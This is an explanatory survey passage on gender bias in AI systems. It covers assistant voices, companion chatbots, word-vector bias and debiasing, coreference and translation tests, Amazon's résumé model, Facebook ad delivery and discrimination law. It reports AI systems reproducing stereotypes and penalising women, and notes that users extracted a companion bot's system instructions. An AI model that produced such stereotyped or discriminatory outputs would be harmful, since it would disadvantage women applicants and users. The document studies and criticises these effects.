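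*Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Claremont McKenna College, comes closer to testing the claim by studying reactions to flattering AI voices. Contrary to Feuer's prediction, participants rated the male-coded AI as warmer than the female-coded one. She concluded that a single brief interaction is unlikely to reinforce gender stereotypes. That seems right, but UNESCO was worried about the effects of years of use, which a short experiment can't rule out.

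A better test would give half of an employer's staff, chosen at random, an assistant with a woman's voice and the other half the same assistant with a man's. Six months later, researchers could ask everyone to divide routine chores between two equally senior colleagues, Anna and Anders. If the staff with the female assistant gave Anna more of the chores than the other staff did, the habit would have carried over. The experiment in which people paid Johanna less does not show this, because they did not then have to decide what to pay a woman.

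The missing evidence matters less to critics who, like Blodgett and colleagues, object to the portrayal itself. In their moral judgement, which others can reject, a company that gives hundreds of millions of people a cheerful female servant portrays women badly even if its customers behave no differently afterwards.

### Expressive voices and companion characters

The first assistants gave scripted replies, so it was easy to say who was responsible for them. It became harder once language models began to compose the replies. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could listen to speech and reply with laughter and changes of tone. The demonstration used a female voice called Sky. When a presenter praised ChatGPT, it replied that he was making it blush.

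Thirteen years earlier, a writer had given Siri almost the same joke. This time the model presumably had no script and produced the line from patterns in its training data and from post-training that had encouraged a lively manner. But OpenAI had chosen the voice, called Sky. The actress Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI companion in the film *Her*, said the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT because people would find her voice comforting. She had declined, and she thought Sky sounded very much like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress and that it had not intended a resemblance, but it withdrew the voice.

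Companion characters, which companies design for friendship or romance, go further. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, an animated young woman in a short black dress, to its chatbot Grok. Users soon extracted xAI's instructions to the model, which were to act as the user's girlfriend and be madly in love, codependent and extremely jealous. Users who pleased Ani could unlock more revealing clothes for her. Musk said a male companion, Valentine, was inspired by Edward Cullen of *Twilight* and Christian Grey of *Fifty Shades of Grey*, two rich and controlling romantic heroes.

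xAI specified the appearance of its companion character Ani, her jealousy and the rewards for pleasing her before the model produced any text. The model then wrote her lines, drawing on what it had learned about how a jealous girlfriend talks, so she might offer to give up her job for the user without anyone having scripted it. On services such as Character.AI, where users can write the characters themselves, a user may specify the gender norms and the company may only host the character.

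These designs also borrow from older fiction. Kitson cites the film scholar Amy Chambers, who found in 2018 that science fiction films usually make male AIs threatening and female AIs obedient. One obedient example is Joi in *Blade Runner 2049*, a hologram that customers order as a companion. A language model's training text probably includes a good deal about such characters, so it is hard to say how much of Ani's devotion came from the instructions and how much the model would have shown without them.

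### The case for letting users choose

A natural reply is that people choose these voices and should be free to. Using a woman's voice because it sounds pleasant doesn't obviously wrong anyone, and an adult who wants a jealous cartoon girlfriend can say that novels and films have long offered similar fantasies. If the habit doesn't carry over to real women, it is hard to justify taking the choice away.

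This is a good argument against banning female voices, which the UNESCO report did not propose, but a poor one for a female default. Many people never change a default, so the fact that they keep it reveals little about what they want. Feuer found that participants had more emotional trust in an AI of their own gender, which suggests that no single default would suit everyone. Apple's set-up question respects users' freedom better than its old default did.

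The argument also covers only what users choose. They can pick a voice, but Apple's writers, not users, decided that Siri would flirt with people who called it a bitch in 2011.

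## 2013 to 2020: gender associations learned from text

Apple's writers wrote Siri's replies, but language software in the same years learned its associations between gender and work from text. These associations were stored in word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. After a fast way of learning word vectors appeared in 2013, they became common in software for tasks such as web search and reading CVs. By 2016, researchers had shown that in one widely used set of word vectors, "computer programmer" was closer to "he" and "homemaker" was closer to "she".

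### How software learns word vectors

Words with related meanings tend to have similar neighbours. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", while "trombone" rarely does. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, used this regularity in a training method called skip-gram. A program goes through a large body of text one word at a time and tries to predict the words around each one, up to ten on either side, with less weight on the distant ones. A sister method tries to predict a word from the words around it. *Speciesism in everyday language*, a study of how English treats animals, illustrates this with the phrase "please put the knife on the table", in which the program must guess "knife" from the other words.

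Suppose a skip-gram program reads "the nurse said she was tired". With "nurse" as the current word, it calculates how probable it was to find "she" nearby. The formula, from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), is:

p(she | nurse) = exp(u(she) · v(nurse)) / Σ exp(u(w) · v(nurse))

Here v(nurse) is the vector that "nurse" has as the current word, and u(she) is the separate vector that "she" has as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Dividing by the sum over every word w in the vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to one. The program then adjusts the vectors slightly to make the words that actually occurred more probable, and moves on.

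After billions of these small changes, words that predict the same neighbours have similar vectors. If "she" and "her" appear near "nurse" and "receptionist" more often than near "engineer", the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" shift in a shared direction. This happens because training adjusts the vectors to improve predictions, and leaving gender out of the vector for "nurse" would make predictions about this text less accurate. The engineers chose the text and the prediction task, but they didn't specify what the program should learn about nurses. There is no sign that they had thought about it, so this was a fairly clear case of unanticipated bias.

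### Man, woman and computer programmer

Word vectors became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. If a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman", the nearest remaining word is "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried the same arithmetic with occupations. They used vectors that Google had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. Subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gave "homemaker". Subtracting "father" from "doctor" and adding "mother" gave "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues remarked that one might have hoped for better from text written largely by professional journalists.

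They also measured where each occupation lay on a line from "she" to "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. American crowd workers rated how stereotypically male or female the same occupations were, and their ratings correlated moderately with the positions on the line (0.51). Vectors learned from web pages by another method put the occupations in a similar order (the two sets correlated at 0.81), so the pattern was not limited to Google or to journalists.

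The vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male", even though "male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse". Writers presumably mention a nurse's sex mainly when they expect it to surprise the reader. Counting only these two phrases would therefore link nursing with men, whereas the vector reflects all the contexts in which "nurse" appears.

The analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" was weaker evidence than it looked. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard analogy program is not allowed to return any of the words in the question, so it could never have answered that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor. When they removed this restriction, the same arithmetic on the same vectors gave "doctor" for "doctor" and "computer programmer" for "computer programmer".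 "Homemaker" was only the highest-ranked of the words the program was allowed to return.

However, removing the restriction doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. Without it, the program also tends to complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies drops from 74% to 21%. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are apparently so similar that swapping them often leaves the result closest to the original word. The program can therefore return "doctor" whether or not the vectors contain a stereotype, so the analogy is a poor test of either the presence or the absence of bias.

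Nissim and colleagues found that other technical choices mattered too. Bolukbasi and colleagues' second method ranked pairs of words by how well they matched the pair "she" and "he". With their settings, this method completes the doctor analogy with "midwife". A stricter limit on how far apart the two words may be gives "doctors", and a larger vocabulary gives "gynecologist", which had missed the original cut-off of 50,000 words by fewer than 2,000 places. Even "gynecologist" is hard to interpret, since its link with women may come from the patients.

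The second method produced the other main result of the 2016 paper. Of the 150 top-ranked pairs, at least five of ten crowd workers judged 29 to be stereotyped, such as sewing and carpentry, and 72 to be appropriate, such as queen and king. That count also needs some caution, because the method scores a pair of identical words as zero and so can't propose that "she" is to surgeon as "he" is to surgeon. The positions of the occupations on the line from "she" to "he" don't have this problem, because measuring them doesn't require excluding any answers. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases but object to using analogies to show this.

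### A test borrowed from psychology

Psychologists study associations that people may not admit to with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built a version for word vectors in which closeness replaces speed. Their Word Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is:

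s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over the words a in A) − (average of cos(w, b) over the words b in B)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

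In a small invented example, each word is represented by only three numbers. "He" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "she" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and each is the only word in its attribute set. Target set X contains "engineer" and "mechanic", and Y contains "nurse" and "receptionist". "Engineer" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), so its cosine with "he" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.48.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association s |
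|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.480 | −0.480 | 0.960 |
| mechanic | (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) | 0.600 | −0.168 | 0.768 |
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.000 | 0.960 | −0.960 |
| receptionist | (−0.48, 0.8, 0.36) | 0.096 | 0.864 | −0.768 |

The average association is 0.864 in X and −0.864 in Y, a difference of 1.728. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.869, gives an effect size of about 1.99, just under the maximum of 2.

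To check whether a result is due to chance, the test compares it with the results from every other way of dividing the same target words into two equal sets. Four words can be divided in only six ways, too few for this example to be convincing. The gender tests of Caliskan and colleagues use eight words in each set, which allows 12,870 divisions.

Caliskan and colleagues tested word vectors learned from 840 billion words of web text, using word lists that psychologists had already used on people. Men's names such as John and Paul were associated more with career words such as "salary" and "office", and women's names such as Amy and Joan more with family words such as "parents" and "wedding", with an effect size of 1.81. The effect size was 1.06 for associating men with mathematics and women with the arts, and 1.24 for men with science and women with the arts. The vectors reproduced every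 association they tested, including a harmless one about flowers and insects.

The same three gender tests on people had given effect sizes of 0.72, 0.82 and 1.47. The career effect in web text, 1.81, is more than twice the 0.72 found in people, but the two can't be compared as measures of prejudice because the first reflects variation between words and the second reflects variation between people. The 1.81 means that men's names are more closely associated with career words, relative to family words, than women's names are. Women's names could still be closer to career words than to family words.

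Despite these limits, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) called the test the most popular measure of bias in word vectors, and researchers have since adapted it to chat models.

Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors with US labour statistics for 2015. Across 50 occupations, a word's association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the job. That is a high correlation for a program that was not given the statistics. But correlation mostly measures whether the occupations are in the right order and correctly spaced relative to one another. It would still be 0.90 if every occupation moved an equal distance towards "he".

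### A century of printed English

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used a separate set of word vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, learned from American texts and Google's collection of scanned books. They measured whether each occupation lay closer to female or male words, and by how much, then compared the results with census records. In every decade, occupations with more women lay closer to female words, but occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to male words.

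In Google's modern news vectors, occupations split evenly between men and women had little bias either way. The share of women in an occupation explained about half of the variation in bias between occupations, a correlation of 0.71. Caliskan and colleagues had found a much higher correlation, 0.90, but they used different vectors, a different measure and fewer occupations. Anyone who quotes a single figure for how well word vectors match the labour market should probably say which vectors, measure and occupations it is based on.

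On average, occupations became less strongly associated with men from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women took these jobs. In the preprint of the same study, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) also traced adjectives. In 1910 the adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", and in 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". "Hysterical" was among the top five in 1920 but was no longer in the top hundred by 1990. Words for intelligence moved closer to women, especially after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no clear trend.

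The adjectives changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, which Garg and colleagues connect with the women's movement. The timing fits, but the vectors only show when people's writing changed, so researchers can't use them to separate the movement's influence from that of other changes, such as more women working. Garg and colleagues also warn against reading much into any single word's rank, because the vectors are noisy.

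Another result in the preprint complicates the good fit with labour statistics. In a statistical model that predicted the bias in the news vectors from both the share of women in an occupation and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypical it was, only the ratings made a significant contribution. Some later language models similarly matched people's beliefs about jobs better than the actual share of women in them. This is probably because writers have a rough, sometimes exaggerated idea of who does which job, and their text reflects it.

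*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the association test to Wikipedia in 82 languages and to web text in 75. The stereotypes were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. However, the study mostly used translations of the English word lists. The contrast between "career" and "family" may capture gender norms better in the countries where psychologists invented the test than in places where few men or women have careers in the American sense.

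### Removing gender from the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a repair that needs only some geometry. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", calculated the difference within each pair, and found the one direction that these differences mostly share. With that gender direction written as g, a vector of length one, the repair for each word that ought to be neutral is:

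w′ = w − (w · g) g

The program then stretches w′ back to length one. In the invented example, "he" minus "she" is (1.6, 0, 0), so g is (1, 0, 0). For "nurse", the product w · g is −0.6. Subtracting (−0.6, 0, 0) from (−0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) after stretching. "Nurse" now has a cosine of 0.6 with both "he" and "she". The same steps turn "engineer" into (0, 0, 1), "mechanic" into (0, 0.41, 0.91) and "receptionist" into (0, 0.91, 0.41). All four associations in the table fall to zero.

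Correcting unintended gender associations requires deliberate choices about which words should be neutral, since "mother" should stay female. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They admit that the choice is partly subjective, with "beard" and "rabbi" among the doubtful cases.

By Bolukbasi and colleagues' own measures, the repair worked. The share of generated analogies that crowd workers found stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, and the female counterpart of a male doctor changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of whether related words have similar vectors hardly changed. They recommended the repaired vectors for general use, arguing that software should at least not amplify stereotypes.

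In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the paper on the association test, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) doubted that bias should be removed from word vectors. They argued that removing it changes a system's picture of the world, when the problem is how the system uses that picture. A historian who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work needs the same associations that an employer's software should ignore. They preferred to leave the vectors unchanged and add explicit rules about acceptable behaviour in each application. They also predicted that prejudice would return through proxies, which are neutral-looking words that are associated with gender.

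### How the associations came back

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the proxies remained in the repaired vectors. They took the 500 most male and the 500 most female words by the original measure, leaving out words like "father" that are gendered by definition. A clustering program then divided the thousand repaired vectors into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original genders with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the unrepaired vectors and about 50% expected by chance.

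In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on the repaired vectors of 1,000 words and used it to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9% of them, compared with 98.3% before the repair. They also repeated Caliskan and colleagues' three gender tests using people's names. All three associations were still statistically significant, although the one between men and science was only just so.

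The invented vectors show why. The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" was 0.93 before the repair and is 0.91 after it. The repair deleted the first of each word's three numbers, but the two words are also similar in the second and third. A program given only the fact that "receptionist" used to be a female word can therefore predict that "nurse" was one too, because "nurse" is far closer to "receptionist" than to "engineer", where the cosine is now 0. Real vectors have 300 numbers, and deleting one direction barely changes the similarity of most pairs of words. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction offers a way to measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it".

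Another team had tried to solve the problem during training by pushing gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users could drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster those words by gender with 85.6% accuracy, and their classifier was 96.5% accurate.

Some of this similarity may not be prejudice. Nurses and caregivers do related work, so "nurse" would belong near "caregiver" even if half the people in each job were men. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made this point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for reasons other than gender. They had also noticed that words can be similar because they lean toward the same gender. "Receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the repair, "receptionist" was no longer among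 the five occupations most typical of softball. In addition, Gonen and Goldberg tested the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, and their accuracy would presumably be lower for ordinary words.

The objection is sound as a point about meaning, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to use the repaired vectors to prevent discrimination. A program that learns from past decisions to mark down one stereotypically female word can also mark down the words near it, whatever the reason they are near. Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more serious danger than an embarrassing analogy, and they seem right. The repair removed the most visible part of the association, and a developer who saw the repaired vectors pass the analogy test could have concluded that the rest was gone too.

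### Deciding who "she" is

In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash. The father dies, and the surgeon about to operate on the boy says, "I can't, he's my son." People who are puzzled by it have not considered that the surgeon could be the boy's mother. Software can fail in the same way at coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. Two research groups built tests for this failure in 2018.

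Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, created WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two people by occupation. An invented sentence of this kind is "The mechanic thanked the receptionist because she had found his keys." Here "she" refers to the receptionist, which fits the stereotype. In "The mechanic thanked the receptionist because he had found her keys," "he" still refers to the receptionist but goes against the stereotype. An unbiased program should identify who the pronouns refer to equally well in both versions.

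Zhao and colleagues tested three programs: one with hand-written rules, one that relied on many hand-chosen features of the text, and one neural network. All three did better when the right answer fitted the stereotype, by an average of 21.1 points of F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a program misses right links or adds wrong ones. Since even the program with hand-written rules did better on stereotypical answers, word vectors can't have been the only way gender norms entered these programs.

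The other test, Winogender, comes from Rudinger and colleagues (2018), whose paper has the same main title. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. Three publicly available programs all changed their answers systematically, and the bias for each occupation correlated with US employment statistics. Linking "he" to the surgeon because most surgeons are men is a reasonable guess about surgeons in general, but it leaves out the rest of the sentence, which may show whom the pronoun refers to.

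According to *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* (2018), Zhao and colleagues partly blamed the training data for the bias, while Rudinger and colleagues suspected that it came mainly from the models. The fix that Zhao and colleagues tried is some evidence for their view. They added copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped, so that a sentence about a male mechanic also appeared with a female one, and combined this with corrected word vectors. The gap on WinoBias disappeared, and performance on ordinary coreference tests did not fall significantly.

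Swapping looks more promising than projection alone because it changes what the program learns from, while projection alters a component after the learning is over. It should make a program less likely to rely on the proxies that Gonen and Goldberg found. Still, WinoBias consists of short sentences that researchers wrote to a pattern, and a program that does well on them may fail on a long news story with six people in it. *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* moved closer to such text by collecting naturally occurring passages.

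### Translating a pronoun that has no gender

Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", so translating "o bir doktor" into English without context normally requires adding a gender that the Turkish doesn't specify. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reported that Google Translate rendered the sentence as "He is a doctor" and the matching sentence about a nurse as "She is a nurse". Across the 50 occupations in their labour-market comparison, it used "she" about a quarter of the time and "he" for most of the others. The gender association of the English word vectors predicted the pronoun almost perfectly.

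Google's program and those vectors had probably learned from similar text, so the prediction doesn't mean that the program used the vectors. But translation, unlike the vectors, turns a tendency into an all-or-nothing answer. Suppose that 70% of the doctors in the training text are "he" and 30% are "she". A program that always gives the most probable translation will write "he" for every doctor whose gender is unknown. The male share rises from 70% in the text to 100% in these translations. This increase is called bias amplification, and it happens even though the program has estimated the percentages correctly.

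In December 2018, Google Translate began to show both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for short Turkish sentences such as "o bir doktor". It also began to show both forms of single English words that have a feminine and a masculine translation in French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. The first version had to detect that a sentence was gender-neutral before producing a translation for each gender. In 2020 Google introduced a simpler method, which translates first and then rewrites a gendered result in the other gender, and extended the feature to Finnish, Hungarian and Persian.

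Showing both forms is better than picking one at random or always writing "they", because the user often knows the doctor's gender. It also leaves the underlying associations unchanged, much as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had recommended, and adds a rule about acceptable behaviour. The approach works best for a single sentence on a screen. A page with ten people of unknown gender would have 1,024 possible versions, and a program that translates a whole document or live speech has to produce just one.

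Large language models now do much of the translation, and they can take in far more context than the systems of 2018, but they still show the male default that researchers described in earlier systems. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translations, compares the gender expressed in an English text with the grammatical gender in its Italian translation. It finds a systematic imbalance towards the masculine in translations by language models. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) introduces benchmarks for Basque.

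Translating from English to Italian raises a problem similar to the Turkish one, because English nouns rarely show gender and Italian nouns usually do. "The doctor is tired" becomes either "il dottore è stanco" or "la dottoressa è stanca", and a translator must choose even if there are no pronouns anywhere in the English text. *ConGA* also warns that masculine translations may enter later models' training data and strengthen the default. Its annotations could instead supply pairs of better and worse translations for post-training.

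Italian has traditionally used masculine forms for people of unknown gender, so a translation program can reasonably write "il dottore" when nothing in the text identifies the doctor. But if the text introduced the doctor as Anna two sentences earlier, "il dottore è stanco" is a mistranslation.

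## 2014 to 2026: hiring software, job advertising and the law on intent

A program that translates every doctor as "he" gives readers a false picture of doctors. When an employer uses software with similar associations to choose among applicants, a woman can lose a job. Women can also miss out on jobs when software that has learned nothing about gender buys job advertising as cheaply as possible, or when someone has written a rule against them. The cause matters in court because a woman who can't show that anyone meant to discriminate needs a different kind of proof.

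### Amazon's recruiting model

In 2014 Amazon began building programs to review job applicants' résumés. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular job type and location. They trained the models to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

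Whether a hiring model trained on mostly male résumés favors men depends on what it is trained to do. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to a company, which hires 80 of the men and 20 of the women. A model trained to predict which applicants were hired has no basis for scoring women lower, because the company hired one in ten of each sex. But if engineers use a model to find people who resemble the 100 employees, the word "women's" will count against a candidate, because it appears less often on those employees' résumés than on résumés in the general population. Goodman gives this second explanation for the bias in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*.

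That explanation fits the team's goal of searching the web for promising candidates. But Dastin doesn't report exactly what the models learned to predict, so Amazon's recruiters may also have turned women down more often in the past.

Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally. Dastin's sources said the models could still find other ways to discriminate, and one said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Suppose a model takes one star off Anna's score for "women's" and gives Anders half a star for "executed". The edit restores Anna's star, but Anders keeps his extra half. Engineers could delete "executed" too, but they would have to do the same for every such word among 50,000. Gonen and Goldberg later found the same problem in repaired word vectors, where stereotypically female words still lay close together.

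The story relies on five anonymous sources. Without the models or the training data, outsiders can't check how much the word "women's" lowered a candidate's rating, or whether all 500 models penalised it. The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but didn't rely on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The account is good evidence that the models were biased, but it doesn't establish that any woman was denied a job because of them.

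It gives another reason Amazon gave up. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, and might well have done so even if the models had treated men and women equally.

### How a neutral advertisement reaches mostly men

A woman can miss a job before she has a résumé to send, if she never sees the advertisement. When someone opens a page on a social network, the platform holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Suppose five men and five women are online, and an employer wants as many of them as possible to see a job advertisement. Showing it to a man costs $1. Showing it to a woman costs $2, because a shop selling household goods is also bidding for women's attention. A system that buys the cheapest views first produces these results:

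| Budget | Men who see it | Women who see it | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| $7 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| $11 | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| $15 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

With $7, an employer who insisted on reaching equal numbers of men and women would reach two of each, or four people instead of six. Neither the employer nor the shop wanted to keep women from hearing about the job.

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to run the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries. The advertisement was aimed at all adults, but men saw it about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million times. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men had 45% more views than women.

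Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167% of the time compared with 0.131%, which suggests that the gap did not arise because Facebook had learned that women were less interested. Women were not scarce on Facebook either. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the gap was smaller in countries where more women work or go to school, or that score better on a World Bank equality index, and found no significant relationship. The index check is weaker than the others because the index covered only 42 of the countries, and they counted all the rest as not above the median.

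Lambrecht and Tucker favoured price as the explanation. Facebook suggested that advertisers bid about five cents more to reach women than men, with the largest differences between the ages of 25 and 44. A possible reason comes from a separate retailer's records, in which women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket. The website had set one maximum bid for everyone, so it would have lost the more expensive auctions for women and paid nothing for them. This could explain why it paid the same for a click from either sex, about 12 cents, even if women cost more to reach. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on prices suggestive because they could not see the auctions.

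They repeated the campaign on three other platforms in the United States, and men saw the advertisement more often on all three. On Instagram, only about one view in seven went to a woman, although men also clicked more often there.

Lambrecht and Tucker then tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook rejected this because its rules, based on federal anti-discrimination law, did not allow job advertisements aimed at one sex. The rule was meant to stop employers from excluding women, but it also blocked this attempt to reach them.

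### What Facebook's software added

Prices cannot explain why two job advertisements with the same budget and intended audience reach different people. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this on Facebook, spending more than $8,500 on advertisements. They first confirmed the effect of price by running identical advertisements with different budgets. Those with the lowest budgets reached an audience that was over 55% male, and those with high budgets reached an audience that was under 45% male.

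Ali and colleagues then held the budget constant and changed the content. They aimed an advertisement about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics at the same adults, but the first reached mostly men and the second mostly women. The picture accounted for most of the difference. The gap was there from the start, which suggests that Facebook was not just responding to men's clicks on the bodybuilding advertisement.

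To find out whether Facebook was classifying the pictures in advertisements itself, researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent. Users saw only a white square, but the file still contained the picture. When the researchers aimed these advertisements at all American users, the audience was about 60% male for the invisible male pictures and about 45% male for the invisible female ones. People can't respond differently to identical-looking white squares, so Facebook's software must have been predicting who would be interested.

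Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, targeting the same audience at the same time. The people who saw the advertisements for lumber workers were over 90% male, while those who saw the ones for supermarket cashiers were 85% female. Other advertisers' results could be less skewed, but these show that an employer can aim at everyone and reach almost only men, and that price alone can't explain why.

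The two studies describe different mechanisms. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, women saw an advertisement less often than men did, although they were more likely to click on it. In Ali and colleagues' study, Facebook showed advertisements based on a guess about what men and women like, and that guess reflected a gender norm. Publishing the code would have helped little in the first case because, as Lambrecht and Tucker point out, a regulator would have found only a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

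### A written rule at iTutorGroup

iTutorGroup hires tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In May 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2022), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, accused the company of programming its recruitment software to reject older applicants automatically. According to Claims Journal's *Tutoring Firm Settles EEOC's First Bias Lawsuit Involving AI Software* (2023), the alleged rule rejected women from the age of 55 and men from the age of 60. Reading the code would probably have been enough to find such a rule.

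One applicant discovered this by applying twice. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the software rejected her when she gave her real date of birth, and she got an interview when she applied again with a later one. Her test could show only that age mattered. To learn that the software treated men and women differently, she would also have had to apply as a 57-year-old man.

In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants, an average of less than $1,825 each, but denied wrongdoing. According to JD Supra, the settlement allowed five years of monitoring and also prohibited sex discrimination, although the EEOC had sued only over age.

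Checking an applicant's age against a limit requires no machine learning, although the press called this case the agency's first on AI discrimination. Assessors could have applied the rule by hand, just as they could have applied the points for women at St George's. The limits matched China's usual retirement ages at the time for men and for women in office jobs. iTutorGroup belonged to a Chinese insurance group, so someone may have carried over a norm about when women should stop working, though this is a guess.

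### What a claimant has to prove

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination in hiring. In disparate treatment, an employer treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. In disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason, and the claimant does not have to prove intent. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, although even direct discrimination does not normally require proof of intent.

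To prove disparate treatment, a woman must show that her sex was a reason for the decision. A written rule is among the strongest evidence she can have. If Anna and Anders are both 57, the rule alleged at iTutorGroup rejects her but not him, and she doesn't have to show that its author disliked women. Without such a rule, she has to rely on indirect evidence, such as an employer's false explanation for rejecting her.

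To claim disparate impact, Anna starts with a particular practice and its results. Suppose software passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 20 of 100 women (20%). The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Under guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of an adverse effect. The employer can defend the practice by showing it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, Anna can win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally useful method with less adverse effect on women.

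In a constitutional case in 1979, the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans priority for state jobs, although over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators must have known that this would disadvantage women, but the court held that the law would be intentional discrimination only if they had chosen it because of that effect, not merely in spite of it. By that reasoning, an employer that kept using a model like Amazon's after discovering its bias would not automatically have intended to discriminate, though its knowledge could be evidence of intent.

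Amazon's model is hard to classify for another reason. Nobody programmed it to use sex, which suggests a neutral practice with unequal effects. But normally only women graduate from women's colleges, so marking down those graduates is close to marking down women directly. That could support a stronger case for direct discrimination than the model's treatment of the verb "executed", which men and women can both use.

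### Dutch and French findings on Facebook

European equality bodies have applied the idea of indirect discrimination to job advertising. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in Britain and found that 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw the advertisement for nursery nurses were women. It later ran similar tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France. In February 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and the Dutch foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had indirectly discriminated by gender.

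According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then failed to rebut. The evidence did not have to include Facebook's code. This division of the burden of proof makes sense, since only Meta could examine how its system chose an audience. The institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its software for stereotyping and counteract it. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds that Meta acknowledged that the software can include data on gender.

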